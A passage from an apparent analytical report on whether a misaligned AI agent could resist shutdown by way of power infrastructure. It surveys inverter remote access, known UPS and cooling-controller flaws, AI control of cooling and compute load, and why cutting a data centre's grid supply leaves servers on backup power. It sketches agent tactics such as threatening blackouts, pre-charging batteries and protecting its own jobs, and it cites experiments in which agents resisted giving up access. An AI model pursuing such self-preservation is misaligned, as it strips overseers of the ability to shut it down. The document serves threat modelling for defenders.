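The attackers in Poland had to get past a firewall at each wind and solar farm. Many solar inverters and batteries can also be reached through the manufacturer's servers, because they stay connected to them over the internet. Anyone who controls those servers may be able to command thousands of devices at once. An AI agent might use such access to threaten a blackout, but the access would do little to keep the agent's own servers running.

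### Why manufacturers can reach the equipment

Manufacturers build remote access into inverters so they can update and maintain them. *Proposals for the EU energy security on supply of PV inverters* (2024), from ESMC, an association of European solar manufacturers, lists what a manufacturer's control centre can do through this access. It can shut down an inverter, charge or discharge a battery, limit how much power a site exports, change how the equipment responds to the grid's frequency, and install new software. All of these except installing software are routine commands, so an intruder in the control centre could use them without altering any firmware, as the attackers in Ukraine did with UPS units in 2015.

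Taking the equipment offline is not a simple remedy. ESMC notes that modern inverters have to be online to perform essential grid functions or take part in the power market. For example, a grid operator may need solar farms to reduce their output on a sunny day, and a household may let a company charge its battery when electricity is cheap.

Utilities typically put a firewall between their inverters and the manufacturer, but homeowners rarely have anything comparable. SolarPower Europe (2025), the industry's trade association, notes that European rules make the operator responsible for security, but the operator of a rooftop system is often a family or a small business. Installers, manufacturers and aggregators, which pool many small systems and trade their power, increasingly have remote access to these systems but usually do not have to meet the requirements for operators of critical infrastructure.

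Each home system is small, but Forescout puts their combined output at dozens of gigawatts. A few companies supply much of the equipment. ESMC, citing a report by the consultancy DNV, states that Huawei and Sungrow alone have remote access to 168 gigawatts of European solar capacity. Europe had 338 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2024. ESMC's members compete with both companies. The 168 gigawatts is the capacity of the connected panels, not an amount of power that either company has switched off.

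Owners may be unable to block a vendor's updates, as a case in Germany suggests. The Chinese manufacturer Deye had sold small inverters for balcony solar panels without a protective relay that German standards require, and later offered customers a free external one. Some owners left it uninstalled and set their routers to block Deye's update servers. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, the updates then apparently came from other internet addresses, and inverters without the relay stopped supplying power. The update was not an attack, since it enforced a safety standard.

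### The Deye inverters that stopped working

In November 2024, Deye inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. The BornCity blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to 15 November and describes a photograph of a screen with a message that the inverter was not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom.

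The background seems to be a commercial dispute. Deye also makes inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which had held exclusive US sales rights since 2018, according to BornCity. But other companies had been selling Deye-branded inverters in the US. EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters, noted that the messages on the screens referred to exclusivity agreements.

In *Photovoltaics*, published by the German technology site heise online, Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely and said it had found no evidence that anyone had done so maliciously through its cloud service. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the message when the check fails. Deye said this was meant to prevent the use of inverters that lacked US safety certification. Sol-Ark replied that the inverters were not its products and that it had no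 control over Deye's actions. It offered affected owners a replacement at a reduced price.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because a manufacturer can build in an authorisation check that disables a device without anyone sending a command that day. It is unclear whether the check depended on information from Deye's servers. BornCity interprets Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye shut the inverters down over the internet and that unconnected ones would keep working, but it offers no technical proof.

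The extent of the shutdown is also disputed. Deye told heise online that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had displayed the message, but BornCity collected reports from users in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. In May 2025, EVXL's *Undocumented Devices in Chinese Solar Inverters Raise Security Concerns*, citing Reuters, still described the scale and impact as unclear.

One commenter on the BornCity post, who owned a house in Costa Rica, described going 16 days without power or running water until Deye supplied an unlocking code. Nobody has confirmed this account. If it is accurate, the owner depended on the manufacturer to restart equipment in the house.

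### Undocumented radios in Chinese-made equipment

On 14 May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart to check its security had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. The article, which TechCentral republished, relied on two unnamed people. One said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Both warned that such devices could let someone bypass a utility's firewall.

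The Reuters article's sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined. The sources described no case of anyone using the devices to interfere with power, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. pv magazine India (2025) could not verify the claims, and people in the industry called for more details (ESS News, 2025, *Industry insiders call for more details about Reuters report*). In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

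Huawei, the world's largest supplier of inverters, declined to comment, and six Chinese battery companies that a US Senate bill would exclude from some government purchases did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". The US energy department said that buyers need to know about undocumented functions, even though these "may not have malicious intent". A manufacturer might, for instance, use one circuit board in several products and document only the functions that each product needs.

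Even so, more than 50 Republican members of the House of Representatives cited the report in November 2025 when they asked the Commerce Department to halt imports of Chinese inverters, according to Energy Jobline's *50+ House Republicans ask Commerce to halt Chinese solar inverter imports* (2025).

In an AI shutdown, a hidden radio would matter most if operators tried to isolate a site by cutting its network connections, because a battery with its own mobile connection would stay online without their knowledge. But an agent running on the site's servers could use that connection only if it had already broken into the battery's controller.

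### Flaws that Forescout found

Insecure documented connections can let an intruder in without a hidden radio. According to BetaNews' *Here comes the sun*, Forescout's March 2025 survey of solar equipment covered six of the ten leading vendors: Huawei, Sungrow, Ginlong Solis, Growatt, GoodWe and SMA. It found 46 new flaws, all in Sungrow, Growatt and SMA systems. Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* also catalogues 93 flaws that were already public. It rates 80% of those as high or critical in severity and scores 32% at 9.8 or higher out of 10.

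SecurityWeek reports that some of the new flaws could let an intruder take over a significant number of inverters and use them against the grid, while others could expose sensitive information. Techworm's *46 critical flaws found in solar inverters models of leading brands* adds that an intruder might have been able to run commands on the devices or in the manufacturers' cloud services, and that the three manufacturers have since fixed the flaws. A manufacturer can fix its cloud service for every customer at once, but a flaw in an inverter remains until that inverter is updated.

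The three vendors with no new flaws are not necessarily safer, because the count depends on where researchers looked and how long they spent. SMA is German, so the problem is not confined to Chinese products. ESMC has an interest in restricting Chinese competitors, but it concedes that the risk of an insecure login does not depend on where a device was made. Erika Langerova, who heads cybersecurity research at a Czech university centre, however, argues in PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters* that Chinese manufacturers hurry to market and often ship "very cheap but very insecure products".

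Flaws are also more common than attacks. *Inverter & Supply Chain Cybersecurity*, from the US solar industry association SEIA, describes attacks on solar and storage as less frequent and less severe than those on other parts of the energy sector.

AI may make it quicker to find and use such flaws. In pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026), a researcher named Jakkaru estimates that compromising small inverters made by AP Systems would take about three days without AI and one hour with it. This is one expert's estimate rather than a timed comparison, and a person was using the AI as an assistant. The article treats interference with the components that control the power electronics as a further possibility, so it is better evidence that AI can help someone get into an inverter than that an agent could rewrite the firmware that times its switches.

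### How much disruption could this cause?

Several people and organisations have estimated what would happen if someone misused many inverters at once. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they use different assumptions.

| Source of the estimate | Claimed effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed experts in the Reuters article | Widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supply | Someone controls 3 to 4 gigawatts |
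| Christoph Podewils of ESMC, quoted by DW | Major disruptions to Europe's grid | Someone controls roughly 10 gigawatts |
| Forescout, quoted by SecurityWeek | Instability in power grids | Someone uses the new flaws to control a "large fleet" from three manufacturers |

Reuters does not explain how its experts arrived at their figure, and Forescout presents its own scenario as a hypothesis. The estimates also depend on the intruder being able to use all of the equipment at once. At night, when solar panels produce nothing, an intruder who controls the inverters has little to switch off. Podewils has compared the more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity that uses Chinese inverters to over 200 nuclear power plants, but that figure is the panels' maximum output, which they reach only in strong sunlight.

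Inverters can nevertheless drop out together when they share settings, as they did in Texas in 2022. A US task force quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Foreign Inverter Ban* also warned that foreign manufacturers might be able to make inverters feed extra power into the grid, which could upset local voltage and damage equipment.

DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (June 2026) reported that experts considered a Europe-wide blackout unlikely but thought that someone could use Chinese-made inverters to disrupt particular regions. DW knew of no case of anyone using them to shut down part of a European grid.

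### Restrictions on suppliers and remote access

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law to limit Chinese inverter manufacturers' remote access to the country's solar and wind plants. PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China* reports that ESMC wants every EU member state to adopt similar rules.

The EU has instead placed conditions on its funding. Its economic security doctrine of December 2025 named solar inverters as a high-risk dependency, according to PV Tech's *EU identifies solar inverters as 'high-risk' in new Security Doctrine* (2025). In April 2026, the European Commission barred EU-funded clean energy projects from using solar inverters and battery converters from countries it classifies as high-risk. The ban starts in November 2026 for projects connected to the grid and April 2027 for the rest, according to S&P Global. China's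 commerce ministry objected that the EU had applied the high-risk label without concrete evidence, as reported in Caixin's *Beijing Hits Back at EU Funding Block for Projects Using Chinese Inverters* (2026). The ban does not cover existing equipment or privately funded rooftop systems.

The United States went further in July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. The FCC has this power because devices that emit radio signals generally need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). New foreign-produced models can no longer get that authorisation, whatever the company's nationality, unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security grants an exception. Owners can keep the inverters they have, and retailers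 can still sell models the FCC had already approved, according to *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026).

The official case for the ban is that remote connections could let foreign firms turn inverters off, help foreign governments with surveillance, or expose the equipment to cyberattack (quoted in FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton argued that reliance on China for inverters "puts our entire electrical grid at risk". The Chinese embassy replied that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security, according to *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

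Other objections concern supply. Xu (2026) notes in *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn* that competition over AI is increasing American demand for renewable energy, and therefore for inverters. Touriño Jacobo adds that American factories cannot yet meet domestic demand. In 2020, companies based in the United States accounted for only 7% of US inverter shipments, according to the task force that Norton Rose Fulbright quotes.

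In August, the FCC (2026) narrowed the ban to inverters that can both supply power alongside the public grid and communicate remotely. It also exempted models that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit. Manufacturers may still update the software and firmware of previously authorised inverters if the updates reduce harm to consumers. A complete ban on updates would have closed one route for an attacker, but it would also have left known flaws in place.

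The American ban is only loosely related to the danger from an AI agent. An agent could break into a domestic manufacturer's control centre as well as a foreign one's, and a factory's location is a poor guide to how well the company protects its passwords. Limiting what any manufacturer can do remotely would address the problem more directly. Lithuania's law sets such limits, but only for Chinese companies.

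The ban would probably also miss a backup inverter that supplies only its own data centre. The Department of War reasoned that inverters which cannot connect to the grid have only "local impacts", which people can generally manage on site. That makes sense for protecting a national grid, but a local effect could matter most when people are trying to shut down an AI system.

### What an AI agent could gain

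A manufacturer's cloud service resembles the systems that AI agents broke into in 2026 more closely than a substation does. An agent that gained administrator rights there might find a working shutdown function, which it could use with little knowledge of industrial equipment. No AI agent is publicly known to have done this.

An agent with full control of a manufacturer's service could switch off other people's solar panels, but it could not keep its own data centre running, because it could not close a breaker that staff had opened there. If the site had a large battery that the manufacturer could access remotely, the agent might keep it charged or choose when it discharged. But staff could still disconnect the battery by hand, and a badly chosen command could drain it when the agent needed it.

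The access would be more useful for deterring a shutdown, because the agent could threaten to cause a wide blackout. Carrying out the threat would endanger the agent too, since its own data centre would be running on backup power and the network links it used might fail. An agent with copies on a distant grid would be at less risk.

Once an agent announced such a threat, the manufacturer could take its control servers offline and the grid operator could prepare reserves. Many inverters would probably keep generating without the servers, as the Polish farms did when they lost remote control. This defence would be less reliable if the inverters needed regular permission from the manufacturer to keep running, or if the agent had already damaged their firmware.

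Repairs could then take much longer than restoring power did in Ukraine in 2015. A homeowner can switch off a damaged inverter but usually cannot repair it, and the manufacturer might have to send technicians or replacement parts to thousands of addresses. The grid could recover sooner by drawing on other power stations, so the households might still have electricity while they waited for repairs. But a government deciding whether to defy the agent's threat would have to consider losing that solar power for weeks, as well as the first few hours of a blackout.

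## Security flaws and AI control in data-centre power equipment

An agent that controlled other people's solar inverters might be able to threaten a blackout, but to keep its own servers running, it would have to affect the equipment that powers them. It could break into that equipment through a security flaw, or its operators could already have given it control of some of the equipment. Since 2022, researchers have found serious flaws in data-centre power equipment, but they mostly describe using these flaws to switch equipment off or damage it. Some operators let AI software adjust cooling or computing load, but the published descriptions of these systems do not include any authority to change firmware.

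### Unauthorised firmware in a backup supply

In March 2022, the security company Armis (2022) announced three flaws in Smart-UPS devices made by APC, a Schneider Electric company. Armis named the flaws TLStorm and said they affected more than 20 million devices. The most serious let an intruder install firmware on a UPS over the network without authorisation. According to TechTarget's *Researchers uncover vulnerabilities in APC Smart-UPS devices*, Armis used the flaws in its laboratory to damage a UPS remotely until it gave off smoke.

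Most UPS devices are not open to the internet, but these models had a web page for administrators, so Armis considered the flaws exploitable from outside. Barak Hadad, the company's head of research, told TechTarget that the risk depended on how each company had set up its network. A UPS often shares an internal network with the machines it powers, so an intruder could use it to reach them. An AI agent would instead start on a server and would need the same shared network to reach the UPS.

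Armis reported the flaws to Schneider Electric in October 2021, and updates were available by the time Armis published the flaws. It advised owners to install the updates, change default passwords and check which parts of their network could reach the devices.

TLStorm is direct evidence that an intruder can replace a UPS's firmware over a network. Forescout's test provided only indirect evidence because it used an industrial controller. But Armis destroyed the UPS in its demonstration and did not attempt the harder task of keeping one working while blocking its owner's commands. Smart-UPS devices are also generally much smaller than the modules that supply a 100-megawatt site, so the same attack might not work on those modules.

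Three weeks after the announcement, CISA and the US energy department issued the warning *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices*. Intruders were getting into internet-connected UPS devices, often with the factory-set username and password. The warning does not describe what the intruders did next. The agencies told owners to find all their UPS devices immediately and take the management pages off the internet. If that was impossible, they told owners to put the devices behind a virtual private network and require a second proof of identity at login.

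CISA also noted that IT staff, building staff, maintenance workers or an outside contractor might be responsible for a UPS. A default password can easily remain in use because each group may assume that another has changed it.

### Flaws in management software and cooling controllers

Later findings mostly concern the software and network cards used to control power equipment remotely. In 2023, Trellix's *The Threat Lurking in Data Centers* described flaws in two power-management products. CISA's July 2025 advisory, *Voltronic Power and PowerShield UPS Monitoring Software*, covered programs that monitor and control UPS devices. *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment*, published by the security company Claroty in June 2026, described flaws in the cards that connect Vertiv's UPS devices to a network and in a Trane cooling controller.

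| Finding | Product | Access an intruder needs | Possible effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix, 2023 | CyberPower's power-management software and Dataprobe's power distribution unit | A network connection to the product | Cutting power to connected equipment, damaging it or spying on its owner | Both manufacturers issued updates |
| CISA, 2025 | UPS monitoring software from Voltronic Power and PowerShield | A network connection, but no login | Changing settings, shutting down connected UPS devices or running other programs | PowerShield issued an update; Voltronic had not responded to CISA |
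| Claroty, June 2026 | Vertiv's UPS network cards and Trane's cooling controller | For the Trane controller, a network connection but no login | Interrupting operations or taking over the building's cooling | Both manufacturers fixed the flaws before publication |

The flaws could allow these effects, but there is little evidence that attackers have used them. Trellix knew of no attacks that exploited the flaws it found, according to SecurityWeek's *Power Management Product Flaws Can Expose Data Centers to Damaging Attacks, Spying*. CISA had received no reports of attacks that used the Voltronic and PowerShield flaws. Trellix and Claroty sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about such flaws.

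The Voltronic case is troubling mainly because of the slow response. CISA gave one of the two flaws a severity score of 10 out of 10. The flaws have identification numbers from 2022, so somebody had probably known about them for about three years before the public warning. They also affect other companies' products derived from the same software, and the owners of those products may not recognise the name in the advisory. Without an update from Voltronic, its customers could do little except isolate the software from other networks.

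### What the flaws would let an agent do

An intruder could use these flaws to switch off a UPS, but the attackers in Ukraine did that in 2015 through the device's ordinary controls. Two other effects are closer to shutdown resistance. First, an intruder could change the administrator's password in the Voltronic and PowerShield software, which might prevent staff from using the software to switch off a UPS. But a password lock did not hold for long at the smaller Polish power plant, and data-centre staff could also open the UPS's breakers by hand.

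Second, an intruder who can turn a rack outlet off over the network can presumably turn it on again. If staff cut power to an agent's server that way, the agent might be able to turn the outlet back on, but only from another machine that still had power. Staff could then unplug the server. Nobody has publicly demonstrated either effect against operators who were trying to shut something down.

Hackers could also leave a backdoor in the power equipment and use it later to compromise other systems, according to SecurityWeek. A UPS network card has far too little computing power to run a large AI model, so an agent could not survive by moving there. At most, it could leave code there that helped another copy get back in.

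### How exposed the equipment is

Any of this requires a network path to the equipment. Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, from July 2026, examines more than 750,000 devices in some of the world's largest data centres. About 174,600 of them were infrastructure such as power, cooling and fire-protection equipment. Fewer than 1% of these were directly exposed to the internet, but 18% were "one hop" away, meaning they were connected to a system with risky outbound internet connections. The share one hop away was 41% for power distribution units, 33% for cooling systems and 20% for power-monitoring devices.

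A device one hop away may still be hard to take over, because an intruder would first have to control the neighbouring system and then find a way across. But 86% of the UPS devices used communication protocols that lack basic security, such as a check on who is sending a command, so an agent with a network path to one of these devices may not need permission to change it.

Old firmware is common as well. Claroty found it on 59% of power-monitoring devices and 23% of UPS devices. Updating a UPS takes planned downtime and carries some risk, so operators often put it off. However, outdated firmware does not always contain a flaw that attackers use. Only 101 of the 16,057 UPS devices had one that attackers were known to have exploited somewhere. Another 86 were directly exposed to the internet, more than four years after CISA had told owners to disconnect them immediately. (Some devices may be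 in both groups.)

These figures measure distance from the internet, where a human intruder would usually start. An agent running in the data centre is already inside, but normally on a network for customers' servers that is separate from the one for power equipment. To reach that equipment, it would need a system that connects the two networks, such as a technician's computer or the power-management software. The share of power devices within one hop of a customer's server would be a better measure of this threat, but Claroty does not report it. It does warn that many data centres have "flat" networks, with few internal barriers, and mainly recommends dividing them.

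Claroty also describes a claim from April 2026 that would be much more serious if true. The threat-intelligence company Vecert reported that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked a French data centre and Alpha Technologies, which supplies backup power systems. Killnet claimed to have access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks. The evidence includes screenshots of control screens that the group published itself, and Claroty calls the group's control over the equipment "alleged". There is no public proof that Killnet could command the devices, let alone keep them running against their owners' wishes.

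### AI control of cooling

An agent would not need a security flaw if its operators had already given it control of the equipment. Operators have given AI the most control over cooling, where better settings save a lot of electricity.

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed an AI system that recommended cooling settings to the staff of Google's data centres. Two years later, they let a new version apply its settings directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new version worked. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system picked the combination predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety limits and sent it to the data centre, where a local control system checked the instructions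 against its own limits before carrying them out.

Operators set the limits and could leave AI control at any time, which returned the building to its conventional rules. The system also rejected low-confidence actions and switched to a neutral state if it violated a limit.

The local check is the most important of these safeguards against a misaligned agent, because it ran outside the AI system. An agent might be able to rewrite a limit in its own software, but it would have to break into the local controller to remove this one. Claroty's findings on the Trane controller show that such controllers can also have serious flaws.

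Google's system was very different from the agents in the shutdown experiments. It predicted energy use and chose cooling settings, but could not write programs or send messages. Its history is still relevant because it shows how software can gain authority without anyone breaking in. Staff asked for the system to control the cooling directly because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. Google at first restricted it to a narrow range of settings and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The system cut cooling energy by about 30% on average, which gave the company a good reason to continue.

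Other developers kept the existing controllers in place. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER, an AI system that researchers tested with Trane's parent company, Trane Technologies, in two commercial buildings. BCOOLER chose set points (target values such as a water temperature), and the building's own controllers tried to hold them. If the system predicted that no action was safe, it handed control back to the building's normal procedure.

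Newer systems react much faster. AI servers increasingly use liquid cooling, in which coolant distribution units pump liquid to the racks. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* monitors the racks' power use and adjusts the units' set points within seconds, before temperatures rise. In March 2026, Phaidra announced work on such cooling with the chipmaker NVIDIA and two data-centre companies, CoreWeave and Applied Digital. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Phaidra's AI first learns how a site behaves without controlling anything, and then has to stay within absolute limits. Sacra also says that operators can override it manually, and that the site returns to its original controls if the network connection fails or the sensors become unreliable.

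An AI agent developed at Penn State has less authority than Phaidra's because it only recommends settings to operators, and the researchers tested it on a simulated data centre in Houston (Penn State's *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*). Agents in *LC-Opt*, a simulated test environment, have more authority than Phaidra's because they can control the valves that supply coolant to groups of servers, as well as temperatures and flow rates.

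An agent that can only change set points has much less control than one that can change firmware. The firmware still determines how the equipment reaches the target and when it shuts down to protect itself, and a person can enter a different target. An agent with control of the cooling could let servers overheat, which might make them slow down or switch off, but it could not keep them powered.

### AI control of computing load

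AI software has also started to control how much electricity data centres use. Emerald AI, an American company, sells a program called Conductor that reduces a site's power use when the grid is under strain. It does this by changing the computing work rather than the electrical equipment.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 trial in Phoenix on 256 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. On two days, Conductor cut the GPUs' power use by 25% for three hours during peak local demand. It could limit the power of each chip, pause jobs or give a job fewer chips. Each job belonged to one of four tiers. Conductor could not slow jobs in the strictest tier, but could slow those in the most flexible tier by up to half.

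A second trial ran for five days in London in December 2025, according to Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026). The network company National Grid and EPRI, an electricity research institute, sent 22 requests, some without warning, to a group of 96 GPUs. They based the requests on real events, such as the surge in demand when millions of television viewers switch on their kettles at once. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software met every one of its more than 200 power targets. In response to one surprise request, it cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds.

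Most of the people who wrote the two papers work for Emerald AI. The trials were also small. The London cluster used 130 kilowatts, or 0.13% of what a 100-megawatt site can draw. Emerald AI's founder, Varun Sivaram, argues in National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* that the same approach will work at much larger sites.

Conductor's published functions are limited to capping chip power and scheduling jobs, so it does not need to change power-equipment firmware. The grid company sets the power target, and the tiers determine which jobs the software may slow down. Williams and colleagues do not describe how staff would take over manually. Staff could presumably stop Conductor and manage the jobs with the cluster's ordinary scheduling software.

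A misaligned agent that controlled the software could still use this authority to put its own job in the strictest tier, so that other customers' jobs would slow down first when power was short. People might not notice, because they do not always choose the tiers themselves. According to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*, Emerald's AI agents can predict automatically which jobs can be slowed. Agents in the *SURVAIVAL* experiments resisted giving up access or computing power more often than anything else, so this form of interference may be more likely than an attack on a UPS. But it would protect the agent only from a reduction in power, and an operator could still end its job.

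The software might also affect what people know about power use. In Phoenix, the researchers measured power with the GPUs' own management software, which Conductor also used to limit the GPUs. In London, they compared such readings with separate meters on the racks. An agent that had corrupted the management software would find it harder to hide its power use from a separate meter.

A third trial used two clusters of 80 GPUs each, one in Virginia and one in Illinois. When the researchers limited the power in Virginia, software automatically rerouted some requests to Illinois. The requests came from a testing tool, not real users. Such rerouting is one ordinary way an AI service could survive losing a single site.

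Developers now also want to coordinate computing with batteries and generators. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA founded an alliance to promote flexible data centres. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists discharging stored energy and using on-site or other paired generation among the ways such a site could respond to the grid. AI training can change a site's power use within seconds, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that batteries help most when they are ready before the change happens. Battery controls therefore work better if they are connected to the computing systems and receive advance notice of changes in load.

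Connecting them would bring AI software closer to the equipment an agent would need to keep its servers running. An agent with permission to charge and discharge the batteries could fully charge them before a shutdown it expected. That would gain it minutes with a typical UPS, and perhaps longer at a site with large batteries. It would not need to alter the firmware, and its commands might look like normal preparation for a busy period.

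### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises organisations that want to use AI with industrial equipment. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They also think operators should almost certainly not use large language models for safety decisions.

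An AI system can be limited through least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs for its task. The agencies describe a maintenance system that can read data from equipment and recommend repairs but cannot change anything. Similarly, a program that predicts when UPS batteries will wear out should not be able to switch the UPS off, and a program that adjusts cooling should not be able to install firmware. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. Separate identification would help investigators only if an agent used its own account, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials.

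The agencies also advise operators to keep networks separate. Ideally, the equipment's network sends data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. This works well for software that only gives advice, but is harder to reconcile with software that controls equipment from outside, such as Google's cloud-based cooling system, which communicated constantly with the data centre. Operators who want such control must accept a path into the equipment's network and guard it.

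People cannot approve every change a cooling agent makes when it acts within seconds, so they have to set limits in advance and intervene afterwards. The agencies acknowledge that problems may escalate before operators notice them. They suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or disagrees with another sensor.

Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and their emergency plans should cover how to bypass the AI system. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to do this. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear.

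The advice is voluntary. The risks it lists are mainly errors, unreliable data and attacks by outsiders, and do not include an AI system that resists being switched off. Most of the measures would still help against such a system, because a program without permission to change a UPS is restricted regardless of why it tries to.

The fallback measures are the exception, because they are meant to keep a facility running when its AI fails. If data-centre staff switched the cooling and power from AI to manual control, an agent would lose control of that equipment, but its servers would stay on. To stop the agent, staff would also need a plan for ending its processes or cutting power to the servers without the AI software that normally manages the building.

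## What happens when a data centre's power is cut

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid usually leaves its computers running on backup power, as has happened on a large scale in Virginia. When a data centre in Strasbourg caught fire in 2021, cutting every source of power took a long time, even though everyone involved wanted the power off.

### Why opening the grid connection is not enough

A data hall that draws 30 megawatts and has enough batteries for five minutes, or a twelfth of an hour, stores 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 megawatt-hours. If someone disconnects the hall from the grid, the batteries take over at once. The generators typically start within 30 seconds, when the batteries have used about a tenth of their charge, and then power the hall until the fuel runs out, which fuel deliveries can delay.

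| What people do | What still feeds the servers | How long the servers run |
|---|---|---|
| Open the grid connection | Batteries, then generators | Until the fuel runs out |
| Disable the generators, then open the grid connection | Batteries | About five minutes |
| Open the breakers between the backup supply and the servers | Nothing | They stop almost at once |

The five-minute figure is for a hall at full load. If the hall draws only 10 megawatts, the same batteries last about 15 minutes. An agent that could pause other customers' jobs might lower the load and gain some time, but staff could still walk to the breakers before the batteries ran out.

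Which breakers staff need to open depends on where the batteries are. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes two common layouts. Centralised UPS systems supply 2 to 5 megawatts each, so a 30-megawatt hall would need 6 to 15 of them, not counting spares. Rack-level units supply only 3 to 4 kilowatts each, so the same hall would need 7,500 to 10,000. With rack-level units, opening a breaker in the electrical room cuts off the generators but leaves every rack with its own battery. The servers would run for a few more minutes unless staff shut them off rack by rack.

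Some sites use a third design, in which a heavy spinning flywheel keeps the power on until a diesel engine starts. After a brief dip in the grid voltage, these systems usually stay on diesel until a person switches them back to the grid.

### Data centres that left the grid by themselves

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but they pulled the local voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal.

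About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load, equivalent to 50 halls like the one above, moved to backup power. The utility's equipment disconnected none of it. NERC learned from the owners that some sites had "three-strikes" settings, which typically respond to three voltage dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours, mostly because staff have to reconnect sites with this setting by hand.

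The event is good evidence of what would happen if a utility cut the power to stop the computers, although nobody was trying to do that here. Backup equipment is designed for the loss of grid supply, and it worked for a load equal to dozens of data halls at once. Power Magazine points out that the resulting trouble on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log.

The sudden loss of so much demand raised the frequency slightly and pushed the voltage to 7% above normal. Operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage, but NERC judged that neither rise had threatened the grid.

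A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m. and 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected from the grid. This disturbed the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. Total demand fell by almost 3,800 megawatts. The imbalance was back within limits after nine minutes, and the standards allow 30.

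If a government ordered all of a region's data centres off the grid at once, the sudden disconnection could disturb the grid's voltage and cause other sites to switch to their generators. The grid operator would therefore need to disconnect the sites in stages. Even then, all the servers at those sites might keep running on backup power.

Data centres are not yet subject to NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the second event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for them by 31 December. PJM expects rules to follow in 2027 on how large a disturbance data centres must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. Those rules should make sudden disconnections rarer, but they would not make a site easier to switch off, because it would keep its batteries and generators.

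### The fire in Strasbourg

In the early hours of 10 March 2021, fires started almost simultaneously in a battery room and a UPS room at the French cloud company OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg. The fire destroyed one building and part of another. Nobody was hurt, but about 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point. BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, did not establish the cause. Its report, *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), examines in detail why it took so long to make the site electrically safe.

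| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm went off |
| 00:58 | The order went out to cut the site's power |
| 00:59 | Firefighters arrived |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud staff cut the backup supplies of the burning building |
| 01:28 | Staff cut the backup supplies of the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The utility cut the grid supply from a substation upstream |
| 02:14 | The burning building still had current |
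| About 02:30 | The site was electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
| 03:28 | No current remained on the site, according to BEA-RI's timeline |

The utility thus took 52 minutes to cut the grid supply after receiving the order, and the site took about an hour and a half to become safe. The local fire service gave a less favourable account, according to a summary on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers. It said the supply was effectively off only at 03:28, with current still present in the inverters.

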